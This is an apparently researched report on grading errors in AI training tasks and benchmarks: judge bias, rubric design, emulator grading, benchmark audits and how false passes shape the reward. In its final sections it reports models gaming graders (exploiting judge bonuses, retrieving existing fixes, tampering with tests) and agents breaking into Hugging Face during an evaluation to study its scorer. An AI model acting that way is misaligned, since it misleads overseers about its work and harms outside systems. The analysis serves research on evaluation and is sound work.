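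The experiment shows that training can greatly amplify a judge's preference for self-praise, but not how strongly ordinary judges have that preference, because the bonus was artificial. The model generally began exploiting a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. On an instruction-following task, it began exploiting a bonus for certain words at around step 116 and a bonus for self-praise at around step 478. In two of the eight runs, it never exploited the bonus.

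### Making the judge more reliable

An obvious remedy for inconsistent marks is to ask the judge several times. If a judge marks an item correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three marks will be correct about 97% of the time:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

In practice, an LLM judge's errors are not independent. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that each judge scored consistently but with its own bias. Averaging more of its scores reduces random variation but does not remove that bias.

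A judge may also have little inconsistency to remove when the rubric items are well written. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 marked 510 rubric items about code five times each and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of them. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) found that the marks for 2% of items changed over five gradings when a strong model had written the rubric, and 9% when a weaker one had. Consistent bias therefore looks like a bigger problem for training than random variation, because training can push a model towards whatever the judge reliably overrates.

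Using several judges can help if their biases differ. In the healthcare review, a panel of three models from different companies reached 90% agreement with experts, near the top of the review's range. Using another company's model as the judge also guards against a judge scoring its own company's models too highly. OpenAI's GDPval grader agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models. But different judges can share weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as their strong one, yet both made the same types of mistake in nearly the same proportions.

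A stronger judge costs more, and some evidence suggests that it isn't always necessary. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that small judges gave exam answers the same scores as the most expensive ones, and did not favour longer answers, as long as they had a rubric based on the official solution. No model had been trained to write those answers for the judges, which may explain why the finding seems to contradict the results from training. A small judge may be accurate on ordinary answers and still fail once training has pushed a model towards answers that the judge wrongly scores highly.

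For office work, the judge also needs to open the files, because text extracted from a spreadsheet leaves out the charts and a picture of the page leaves out the formulas. The MKA judge views the rendered pages and runs code to inspect the file's contents. The judge in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which covers models that operate a computer through its screen, can also return to the original workspace. If the task was to export a document, the judge opens the PDF and compares it with the source.

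This also reduces the influence of a confident summary, because the judge can check the work itself. *DUET* (2026) instructs a spreadsheet grader to treat the model's account of its work as an unproven claim, and warns that "length, polish, and confidence are not correctness". The judge's tools still limit what it can grade. OpenAI excluded 12 of GDPval's 220 public tasks from automatic grading, partly because the grader had no internet access and struggled with sounds other than speech.

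Builders can also change the rubric. Adding items that penalise errors and padding would address the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found, but these items are hard to write because the builder has to predict what will go wrong. When Gunjal and colleagues had a model write such items, including them made no difference to the trained model's score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random share of the items at each training step, so that the model can't rely on a fixed template. Scale AI updates the rubric during training by comparing the model's latest answers. Its conference talk abstract, *New Frontier of AI*, claims that this works better than fixed rubrics written by people, but gives no figures.

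Marking many items in one request is cheaper but causes another problem. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a judge's mark on one item can change depending on the other items in the request, even when the work stays the same. Marking each item separately would avoid this, but an average MKA rubric would need 71 requests for every attempt.

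Builders can also limit the judge to what a program can't check. *EvoCowork* (2026), a set of office tasks, uses programs to check formulas and whether figures match across files, and a model judge to assess the spacing and balance of slides. Poeltl and colleagues require a spreadsheet to get every calculated answer right, but let it pass with a few violations of the other criteria, because the judge sometimes reports faults that aren't there.

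## Why failures are harder to find and test for as tasks grow

A memo about couriers fits on a page, so a grader can check all of it. Laboratories also want models to do work that would take a person weeks, such as building a full application. The companies that make training tasks argue that grading gets harder as the work grows. A large product has more components that can interact badly, and its rarest faults take a long time to appear. Broad instructions allow more correct answers. When each attempt takes a long time, so does every repair to the grader. The person who builds the task may also not recognise an expert-level mistake.

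In the recorded staff discussion at Mechanize, Erdil compares two requests that each take one sentence. The first is to raise a password's maximum length from 8 to 16 characters. This means changing one number, and trying five or six passwords is enough to check it. The second is to write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance (GBA), a handheld Nintendo console. An emulator is a program that imitates one machine so that its software can run on another. The GBA emulator has to get the picture, sound and logic right in every game that someone might load, and a fault may appear only deep inside one of them.

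### More parts and more checks

Faults often arise where two parts of a program meet. A program with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 parts make 10 pairs and 50 parts make 1,225. Most of those pairs never exchange data, and good engineers keep it that way, so the number of actual connections grows more slowly. Erdil similarly says that an application assembled from standard components is mostly vulnerable to security holes where the components connect, while one written from scratch can have them anywhere.

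Orlanski followed two coding models through problems solved in stages, with each stage extending the code from the one before. The models differed mainly at the boundaries between parts of the program, such as where it saves data or checks its input. If a model made a wrong assumption there at the third or fourth stage, it built every later stage on that assumption. Orlanski traced only two problems this closely, but they show how an early fault can spread in a long task.

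The grader also grows with the product, and its own mistakes add up. Suppose it has k checks, each of which wrongly rejects good work with probability e, independently of the others. Then:

chance that every check is right = (1 − e)ᵏ

| Checks in the grader | If each errs 1% of the time | If each errs 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 71 | 49% | 93% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |

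The expense report had 4 tests, the rubrics in Google DeepMind's professional benchmark average 71 items, and the invoicing repository had 200 tests. With ten times as many checks, the builder has to cut each check's error rate to about a tenth to keep the full set equally reliable.

Grading errors can have a large effect on training. Suppose a model does a task correctly in 10% of its rollouts, and the grader requires each rollout to pass 200 checks. If each check independently rejects correct work 1% of the time, the grader would accept only 1.3% of all rollouts. The chance that a group of 64 rollouts contains at least one graded as a success would fall from 99.9% to about 58%.

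This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that one wrong check fails the whole attempt. If the score is instead the sum of 71 equally weighted items, one wrong mark changes it by only 1.4 percentage points. The checks are also unlikely to err independently. If all 200 tests could only be wrong together, because the builder had misunderstood one thing about the task, the grader would still be right 99% of the time.

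Models' own faults also tend to cluster in the same tasks. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) gives results for 30 programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 80.9% of each task on average but passed only 40% of the tasks. If every task had ten equal parts that failed independently, the pass rate would be about 12%. In another edition of the table, Android Developers report 82.2% completion and a 28% pass rate for GPT-6 Astra, where independence would predict 14%. With only 30 tasks, the error ranges are wide, and the second result could be chance. Still, the table gives some reason to think that multiplying the success rates of a task's parts overstates how quickly pass rates fall as tasks grow.

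An all-or-nothing grader can reject a lot of nearly finished work. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 long professional tasks, the leading model scored 77.4% on average but fully passed 45.9% of the tasks.

### The long tail of rare faults

Erdil says that faults in complicated software follow something like a power law. A little effort removes the obvious ones, but the rest appear only once in a million or a billion frames of play. At 60 frames a second, a million frames takes less than five hours, but a billion takes more than six months of continuous play. Developers learn about such faults mostly from users' bug reports. His colleague Max Niederman adds that some of the least buggy software, such as cryptography libraries, is often decades old.

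A simple model shows why the last faults cost so much to find. Suppose the most common fault in an emulator appears on average once in 10 hours of play, the next most common a quarter as often, the next a ninth as often, and so on. The fault at rank r then appears at this rate:

rate = 0.1 / r² per hour

That fault appears once every 10r² hours on average, so a tester needs to play for roughly that long to have a good chance of seeing it. Finding twice as many kinds of fault therefore takes about four times as much play.

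| Kinds of fault found and fixed | Hours of play needed | Average time between the remaining faults |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | about 100 hours |
| 20 | 4,000 | about 200 hours |
| 40 | 16,000 | about 400 hours |

One player would barely notice a fault every 400 hours of play, but 100,000 people each playing for an hour a day would run into about 250 faults a day.

The inverse square is only an illustration, since Erdil speaks from experience and gives no measured rate. If frequencies fell with the cube of the rank, finding twice as many kinds of fault would take eight times as long, but the remaining faults would matter less. The model also assumes that the tester recognises every fault on sight and that fixing one does not create another.

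A short test without failures proves very little about such a system. If an emulator fails every 3.3 hours on average, a tester still has about a one in 20 chance of seeing no failures in ten hours. Erdil's rule of thumb for security testing is that ten clean hours give some confidence about the next ten or twenty, but not about the next 10,000.

The hours in the table also have to be varied. In Erdil's experience, hundreds of language models playing users do much the same things unless each is told what to try. A thousand hours of nearly identical play might therefore find no more than the first few hours did. Repeating the same tests has the same weakness. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web framework, found that, in coding agents' attempts at its tasks, running the test suite 20 times worked no better than running it 3 times. Agents wrote more tests on hard tasks, but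 not when they were succeeding.

Builders can get more variety from property-based testing. The builder states something that must always be true, and a program generates thousands of inputs to look for an exception, so the builder doesn't have to write each input by hand. Two of Erdil's examples are bugs this can catch. In one, a user accidentally pastes a whole document into a password box and the page freezes. A builder could require that the page always responds within a second, then generate inputs from one character to a million. In the other, a user selects text in a pop-up window by dragging the mouse, lets go just outside the window, and loses everything because the program treats this as a click to close it. Here the builder could require that text never disappears unless the user discards it.

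Random typing would never trigger the second fault, because only a drag across the window's edge causes it. Property-based testing makes it easy to try many inputs of a given kind, but the builder still has to think of each kind, such as mouse movements.

### GBA Eval

*Introducing GBA Eval* (Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2026) describes a task that Mechanize published as an example of careful grading. A model has 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance (GBA) emulator from scratch in the programming language Rust, and the emulator must run in a web browser.

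The task is large but unusually easy to grade, because the console has no clock and no source of randomness. Pressing the same buttons at the same moments in the same game always produces the same pictures. Mechanize left out the few games whose cartridges contained extra hardware, such as a motion or light sensor.

The builders record the button presses for a stretch of a game, such as its first few levels. The grader feeds the recording to the model's emulator and to Mesen2, a very accurate existing emulator, then compares their pictures frame by frame, as well as their sound. It also runs public test programs that each check part of the hardware's behaviour. According to Epoch AI, the recorded play counts for the largest part of the overall score.

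Stephen Yang, the Mechanize engineer who built the task, says the models' emulators typically do very well when a game starts up and much worse once play begins. If the grader only checked whether games reached the start screen, every model would score much higher. The models also do badly on the test programs, possibly because they had less practice on these than on the standard tests for web browsers.

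Yang blames the models' testing. While they work, the models can run any game with any sequence of button presses on the reference emulator and see the correct result. Most models write tests that press no buttons and just let the game start. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 might press A to get past the start menu, but no model went on to play the game. The faults that appear during play therefore never came up while the models still had time to fix them.

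These models also could not play the games. When Yang gave some frontier models five or six hours just to find the button presses that would get as far as possible in a platform game, they usually reached the first platform but not the second. He estimates that this costs dozens or even hundreds of dollars per game, and Erdil thinks it costs even more. A person can record a whole game in about 30 minutes. Yang puts the cost of this at a dollar or less, which seems too low for half an hour of work, but even at $50 an hour it would be $25.

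Newer models may do better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same two models scored 0.43% and 0.18% on a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the organisation's standard set-up. A model that can play unfamiliar games might also be able to test an emulator properly, but it would still have to decide to do so.

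GBA Eval is therefore evidence that models in the first half of 2026 tested their own work badly. It doesn't show that people can't write tests for large products. Mechanize's engineers wrote a detailed grader for a 24-hour task, and the part the models failed at, playing the games, took a person little effort.

### What human emulator developers missed

The history of emulators shows how human developers test, and it offers some support for the long tail of failures. tikevin83's *GB TAS Verification as Test Automation for Gambatte Speedrun* explains that developers have traditionally combined small test programs with automatic checks that games start. Human developers, like AI models, therefore test the start-up sequence, but they could rely on players to find the remaining failures.

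mGBA's *Game Boy Advance Test Suite* shows how uneven the results were. One part contains 1,256 tests of how the console copies data between areas of memory. The mGBA emulator, from the same project as the tests, passed 1,232 of them. Three other emulators passed 1,060, 1,032 and 998. mGBA's lead may partly reflect its developers' knowledge of the tests.

Long recordings expose further faults. Members of TASVideos, a community that records button presses frame by frame to finish games quickly, play their recordings back on real consoles to check the emulator's accuracy. At the time of one forum post, six GBA recordings had passed this check, five of them for short amateur games. A recording of the commercial game *Fire Emblem* went wrong early in the first level. The real console had one extra lag frame, a frame when the game is too busy to read the buttons, so every later button press arrived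 at the wrong time.

Grading by replay is also risky. A one-frame error in an emulator can throw off the rest of a recording, so the builder has to decide how much credit that emulator deserves. The reference emulator may also be wrong. When one TASVideos member investigated the game *Shrek 2*, every emulator tested counted too few lag frames. A model that imitated the real console perfectly would lose points if it were graded against one of those emulators.

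Even an imperfect reference helps a great deal. *Using an AI coding agent with oracle-based testing* describes how a developer checked each instruction of his new emulator for an older console against an established emulator. He found this comparison hard to build, but calls it the most important design decision in the project. GambiConf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes a stricter check. The author uses Claude Code to turn a GBA game's machine code back into readable source code, which must compile to exactly the same bytes. He reached 51% of the game. A program can check each function separately, so the check stays as reliable for a large game as for a small one.

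Benchmark designers use the same idea for other software. *GameReplica* (2026) has models rebuild web games from their pixels alone, at several levels of complexity, and grades the copies against the originals. However, a reference exists only when someone has already built the product or something that behaves like it, so a company that wants a new application has nothing to compare it with. Yang and colleagues say that GBA Eval is only one test case and that its rankings don't necessarily reflect general software engineering ability.

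### Open instructions

In the emulator task, the model can organise its code in any way without making grading harder, because the grader checks the pictures and sound rather than the steps that produced them. If a task leaves ten decisions open, with two reasonable options for each, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, acceptable combinations. A test that requires the builder's choice on every decision accepts only one of them, while a test of the outcome can accept them all without the builder having to list them.

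Failures are harder to test for when the desired outcome isn't fully defined in advance. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) point out in *How to fully automate software engineering* that running an existing set of thorough tests is easy, but it is much harder to judge whether a model has understood a customer who has no full specification in mind, written code that others can maintain, or avoided decisions that will be hard to reverse. For example, an application can work perfectly when delivered but have code so tangled that the next small change takes a month.

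A task with several stages can catch some of this. If later stages require the model to change its own earlier code, as in the problems Orlanski studied, a poor design may cause failures that fixed tests can detect. But the added stages make the task even longer, and they cover only the changes the builder planned.

### Slower repairs

After each repair to the grader, the builder must wait for new rollouts, and the wait grows with the length of the task. Mechanize tells applicants to expect many rounds of this. More computers can't shorten the wait if each repair depends on the results of the previous round. Ten rounds of fresh 24-hour attempts take at least ten days, compared with two hours for 12-minute attempts.

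Some of this delay is avoidable. If a repair changes only the grader, the builder can first run the new grader on saved attempts. She needs new attempts when she changes the instruction or the environment, or when she wants to see whether models have found another way to cheat.

New attempts also cost money. The Android figures work out to about $52 per task for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $13 for GPT-6 Astra. A builder who wanted 64 new attempts after every repair would pay between $800 and $3,400 each time.

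Mechanize expects tasks to become too complex for one engineer and to need teams. Besiroglu and colleagues go further, arguing that building tasks for long projects will take months of continuous attention. Both predictions come from a company that sells this labour, though simple arithmetic about long attempts supports them at least in part.

### Recognising an expert-level mistake

All these methods depend on someone being able to recognize a mistake. Erdil argues that as models improve, their errors become harder to notice without becoming much less serious. His main example is mathematical proof. He says many long proofs by human mathematicians contain errors, but a good mathematician's errors are usually easy to repair. A model's proof, he says, can look just as convincing but depend entirely on one false step. He gives no measurements for this, and admits that he can't fully explain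 why the errors are so hard to catch.

Part of his explanation is that when another model checks the proofs, training comes to reward errors that the checker misses, much as it did with the weaker rubric judge at Scale. People are likely to miss the same errors. The checker also has the harder job, because it has to examine every line for a single hidden error that could be anywhere in the proof.

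Niederman objects that checking an answer should never be harder than producing one, because a checker could always solve the problem again and compare. Erdil replies that this assumes a perfect checker. Mathematics has something close to one in proof assistants such as Lean, which verify each logical step, but there is nothing comparable for legal briefs or software designs.

People also approve faulty graders. Reviewers checked each repository task in SWE-bench Verified and kept those that seemed fair. According to Yang and colleagues, OpenAI later analysed a subset and found that nearly 60% of those problems had tests that would reject correct solutions. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the share in the whole set is probably lower. Experts also often disagreed about finished work in OpenAI's GDPval study.

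A builder can plant faults to measure how well a grader or reviewer catches them. When Scale AI replaces a rubric item with a fixed test, it runs the test on deliberately defective work to confirm that the test catches the defect. If a reviewer found 15 of 20 faults planted in a spreadsheet, the builder could estimate that the reviewer catches about three quarters of similar faults. The estimate would probably be too high for mistakes the builder couldn't have imagined, which are the ones that worry Erdil.

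Models can help by reading long records that people would struggle to finish. Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* describes a project in which Claude Opus 5 monitored another AI system's log as that system played the game. Opus changed the options available to the system when it got stuck, and viewers contributed tips. The list of changes grew to 474 entries, most of which paired one failure from the log with one fix. The list also illustrates the long tail of failures that can occur even in a well-understood game from the 1990s.

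Those failures were easy to see, however. The player walked into one closed entrance 53 times and crossed the same ladder 124 times in ten minutes. A wrong assumption in a financial model doesn't produce such visible signs. To learn why models had failed, as well as whether they had, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays along with the models' written reasoning.

Extra computing power can make an AI checker somewhat better than the model it checks. Yang suggests running a hundred checkers at once, each focused on a single game, whereas the model that wrote the emulator had to handle everything else too. He expects small gains at a very high price. A laboratory behind the frontier can check its model more cheaply by using a stronger company's model, but this option isn't available to the laboratory with the best model.

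## How often graders are wrong and what models learn from the errors

Even graders that experts have reviewed often make mistakes. A grader can reject good work (a false fail) or accept bad work (a false pass). Laboratories rarely publish error rates for their private training tasks, so most of the evidence comes from audits of benchmarks, the public task sets that companies use to compare models. Estimates of the share of tasks affected range from about 5% to nearly 60%, partly because the auditors sampled tasks differently and looked for different mistakes.

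### Audits of coding tasks

The highest figure comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the audit that Yang and colleagues cite. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 repository tasks, each approved by three engineers. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that wasn't in the instruction. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the instruction. For example, one instruction described a single bug, but the tests covered two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

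The 82 faulty tasks (59.4% of 138) would make up about 16% of the full set of 500 even if the other 362 tasks were all sound. That is more than the 5–10% Epoch AI had previously estimated, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

The best evidence of the opposite error on the same benchmark is METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, recruited four maintainers of the original software projects to review 296 AI-written code changes as they would any contribution. They would have accepted only about half of the changes that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for the reviewers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had actually adopted. Many rejections were for poor style, so the rejection rate isn't a false-pass rate, but some of the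 rejected changes failed to fix the bug or broke other code.

METR's reviewers also looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, across 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected change on only one task. This is compatible with OpenAI's much higher figure because OpenAI counted faulty tasks among those that o3 struggled with, and because a model can fail an unfair test with work that is also wrong.

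OpenAI recommended a set of longer tasks, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing its 731 public tasks. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, while engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the whole set is broken. The true share could be higher, because neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter passed. A separate audit of the full set, reported in *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

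The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, then even a model that solved every sound task must have passed at least a third of the broken ones to reach that score. Some tests are too lenient. The engineers' most common complaint about 9.4% of the tasks was that an incomplete fix could pass. A model may also have seen the original code. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the instruction. In one case, the model's reasoning showed that it remembered a parameter from the software's release notes that the instruction didn't mention.

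The data company Datacurve randomly sampled 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, ran ten model configurations on each three times, and had a model judge examine every attempt. The tests rejected 24% of the solutions the judge considered correct and accepted 8.5% of those it considered incorrect. Datacurve reports corresponding rates of 1.1% and 0.3% for its own competing benchmark, DeepSWE. That benchmark has 113 tasks from 91 repositories, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*.

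### Audits of mathematics and office tasks

Even a grader that only compares an answer with an answer key can be wrong. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After people checked the problems, Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Those 147 problems made up 42% of the original 350.

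Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld, a set of 361 tasks on a Linux computer, such as editing a slide or exporting a spreadsheet. One reviewer inspected every task and another checked a random sample. About 10% of the tasks had serious errors. In one, the instruction specified hire cars from the 10th to the 11th, but the grader also required a pick-up and return time of noon. In another, the user wanted to zoom out "a little bit" from a spreadsheet at 260%, and the grader accepted any lower zoom level, including an unreadable 10%. About 10% of the tasks also rely on live websites, so their graders can become unfair when a site changes.

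In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) sampled 150 attempts that graders had failed on five sets of browser, office and desktop tasks. Two models from different companies judged every attempt, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every case where the models disagreed. The researchers concluded that 15.3% of the fail verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4–22.0%). In 16 of these cases the tested model had done the task, and in 7 the task was impossible, for example because a website demanded proof that the visitor was human. The sample contained no wrong verdicts on WorkArena, where the grader checks particular fields in a business database.

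The 15.3% is a share of fail verdicts, not the share of good work that graders reject. Suppose a grader fails 60 of 100 attempts, 10.7% of those fails are unjustified, and every pass is correct. The grader then rejected about 6 of 46 good attempts, or 14%. If it failed 90 of the 100 with the same share of unjustified fails, it rejected about 10 of 20 good attempts. On hard tasks, a grader with a modest share of wrong fails can therefore reject half of a model's successes.

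Dong and colleagues included no passed attempts, a gap that *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) partly fills. It reports that the built-in graders of several web benchmarks wrongly accepted more than 20% of failed attempts. Its researchers used their own grader as the reference, so the rate is only as reliable as that grader. They also reviewed 30 attempts that human annotators had labelled successful and disagreed with 8 of the labels.

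A more direct way to find false passes is to give the grader work known to be wrong. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) did this for six benchmarks, mostly by slightly damaging a correct solution and running the official grader on the result.

| Task set | Tasks tested | Confirmed faults |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 146 | 33 accept some nearly correct attempts, and 24 have a database check that doing nothing passes |
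| Agents' Last Exam (professional projects) | 82 | 27 accept wrong work or reject correct work |
| DeepSWE (code repositories) | 106 | 36 give full marks to a correct change with one block removed |
| MCP-Atlas (questions answered with software tools) | 500 | 72 get a different verdict when the model judge marks the same answer twice |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 33 | 6 accept damaged output |
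| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 39 | 3 accept damaged output |

On the 33 customer-service tasks in the first row, the grader missed about half of the attempts that skipped a required step or got one detail wrong. Doing nothing passed the database check on 24 tasks, and 23 of those had no other check, so a model that did nothing got full marks on them. A grader for a data-processing project compared five totals but did not check which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks to an output that assigned every transaction to an unknown customer.

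The DeepSWE result is compatible with Datacurve's 0.3% false-pass rate because the two measure different things. Datacurve looked at what models normally submit, which is rarely a perfect solution with one block missing. Zhang and colleagues looked for weaknesses that an unusual attempt could expose. RL favours any attempt that passes, so false passes that are rare in an audit of ordinary attempts can become common during training.

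Whether graders look too strict or too lenient also depends on how people search for faults. Among the 158 suspected faults in Agents' Last Exam that survived a first review, 91 made a grader too lenient and 29 made one too strict. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes 28 faults that the builders of a set of software tasks found in their own graders, of which 24 wrongly failed attempts and only 2 wrongly passed them. The builders found many of these faults by investigating why attempts had failed. Someone may look into a puzzling failure, but has less reason to check a wrongly passed attempt because it looks like a success.

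### What benchmark audits reveal about training tasks

Private training tasks may be worse than benchmarks. Stephen Yang of Mechanize says in a staff discussion that laboratories need far more tasks for training than for evaluation, so they buy cheaper ones in bulk. Erdil adds that a laboratory may run a trusted evaluation task many times but use a training task only a couple of times, so perfecting each training task is less worthwhile. Both have an interest in this argument because their company sells carefully made tasks, but a low price per task leaves less money for checking.

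There are also reasons to expect fewer errors. The SWE-bench sets reuse tests that programmers wrote to check one particular change, and OpenAI attributes many of the faults to this. A builder who writes the instruction and the grader together can make sure the two match. A laboratory can also repair or drop a private task at any time, while benchmark maintainers are reluctant to change theirs because changes make old and new scores hard to compare.

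Training automatically filters out some grading errors, but not false passes. If an unfair test makes a task impossible, every attempt fails, so the model learns nothing wrong. But if a grader wrongly accepts 1% of attempts at an impossible task, a group of 64 attempts has a 47% chance of containing at least one pass. The task then looks hard but useful, although every rewarded attempt is wrong.

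For these reasons the audits can't provide an error rate for training tasks, but they show that several rounds of expert review can miss many faults. People who build and buy training tasks also take these faults seriously. When Barber and Denain asked what makes a good environment, their interviewees most consistently named resistance to cheating. One said that a high reward "must mean the task was actually solved".

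### How a few false passes can dominate the reward

On a hard task, even a low false-pass rate can do a lot of damage. Suppose a model does the task correctly in 2% of its attempts, and the grader accepts 1% of wrong attempts and rejects 20% of correct ones. Of 10,000 attempts, 200 are correct and 160 of those pass. Another 9,800 are wrong and 98 of those pass. The share of rewarded attempts that are wrong is therefore:

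98 / (160 + 98) = 38%

| Attempts that are truly correct | Rewarded attempts that are wrong, with 1% false passes | The same, with 5% false passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 71% | 93% |
| 2% | 38% | 75% |
| 10% | 10% | 36% |
| 30% | 3% | 13% |

This happens because the model makes many wrong attempts, and the grader can mistakenly pass any of them. This is another argument for the minimum pass rate of 2–3% that Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted. It also means the tasks at the edge of a model's abilities, which builders work hardest to find, need the most accurate graders.

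When a model succeeds on 2% of attempts, false passes do more harm than false fails. Eliminating every false fail would lower the share of passes that are wrong only from 38% to 33%, while halving the false passes instead would lower it to 23%.

GRPO adds to this difference. When 2 of 64 attempts pass, a wrongly accepted attempt is strongly reinforced, with an advantage of +5.6, while a wrongly rejected one gets the same slight penalty as the other failures (−0.18). With the error rates above, about 17% of groups would have at least one passing attempt but no correct ones among those that pass, so the model would be reinforced only for wrong work. On easy tasks, wrong rejections matter more. If 62 of 64 attempts pass, a wrongly rejected one gets −5.6.

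### Random errors and repeatable ones

Experiments show that RL can still work well when many of the grader's verdicts are wrong. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), Lv, Xie and colleagues trained the small model Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed 40% of the grader's verdicts. The model's accuracy rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% when the verdicts were all correct.

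A short calculation explains how this is possible. Let a be the share of wrong attempts that the grader accepts and b the share of correct attempts that it rejects. If the errors are random, an approach to the task that is correct with probability c earns on average:

expected score = a + (1 − a − b) × c

A better approach still earns more reward on average than a worse one as long as a and b add up to less than 1. When 40% of verdicts are reversed, the average difference in reward between correct and wrong attempts shrinks to a fifth of its normal size, but correct attempts still earn more. With 1% false passes and 20% false fails, 79% of the difference remains. The 98 wrong attempts in the earlier example may have little in common, so their effects on the model would largely cancel out over many groups, while the 160 correct attempts move it in a consistent direction.

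Another 2025 paper, *Spurious Rewards*, gives a reason not to rely too heavily on such results. Shao, Li and colleagues trained a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with random rewards. Its score on a mathematics test still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Models from other families, such as Llama 3, gained little or nothing. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so training must have brought out a skill or habit that the Qwen model already had. Noise may do more harm when a model has to learn something new, as on tasks built around its failures.

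Random errors are the least harmful kind, but most graders repeat the same mistake on the same kind of work. In Scale's experiments with a weak rubric judge, the share of credit that was unearned grew during training because the model learned what the judge overrated.

Suppose the honest approach to a task passes 1.6% of the time, as in the example above, and one trick always passes. If the model tries the trick once in 1,000 attempts, 10,000 attempts produce about 160 honest passes and 10 passes by the trick. An auditor would probably consider this grader very reliable. But training rewards the trick every time and honest work rarely, so the trick becomes more common. Once the model uses it in 5% of attempts, it accounts for 500 of the roughly 650 passes in 10,000 attempts. A grader's false-pass rate therefore depends on the model, and a rate measured before training can be far too low by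 the end.

### Reward hacking

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. The model might tailor its code to the few cases the tests cover, interfere with the program that runs the tests, or look up the answer. This doesn't require an intention to deceive. If such behaviour appears by chance and earns a reward, the training update makes it more likely, just as it would for a real solution.

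How often models cheat depends on the task as well as the model. METR reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of its attempts at one set of software tasks and about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees said in early 2026 that models had become better about this over the previous year, but that cheating was still a top concern. One founder said that making a grader robust takes "many many iterations".

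More recent evidence shows that models still often look up answers when they can. In a June 2026 test by Cursor, Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved an existing fix in 63% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it passed (Hyrax, 2026). When Cursor cut off access to such fixes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories (The Decoder, *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*).

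Cursor's figures also show how much the treatment of cheating affects a score. The score is 87% if every retrieved fix counts as a success and about 32% if every one counts as a failure. Running the model again without access to the fixes gives 73%, which suggests that it could have solved most of the tasks where it retrieved one by itself. It is debatable whether retrieval is cheating, since programmers can usually look for existing fixes at work. But a model that retrieves fixes in training gets little practice at debugging.

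METR faced this choice in June 2026 when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR scored the attempts in which the model had cheated, and METR did not consider its figures robust. Suppose a hypothetical model passes 60% of eight-hour tasks but cheats in a third of those passes. Its time horizon is more than eight hours if cheating counts as success, but less than eight hours if cheating counts as failure, because the pass rate is then 40%.

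A model's focus on its score can also lead it to act outside the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR investigated and concluded that their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### From cheating to other misbehaviour

Anthropic found that learning to exploit tests can damage a model's behavior well beyond coding (*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, November 2025).

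The researchers started with a model trained only to predict text. They told it about ways to cheat on coding tests, either by training it on invented documents that described these methods or by mentioning them in its instructions. They then trained it with RL on coding environments from Anthropic's production training, choosing ones they knew were open to cheating, and the model learned to cheat, as expected.

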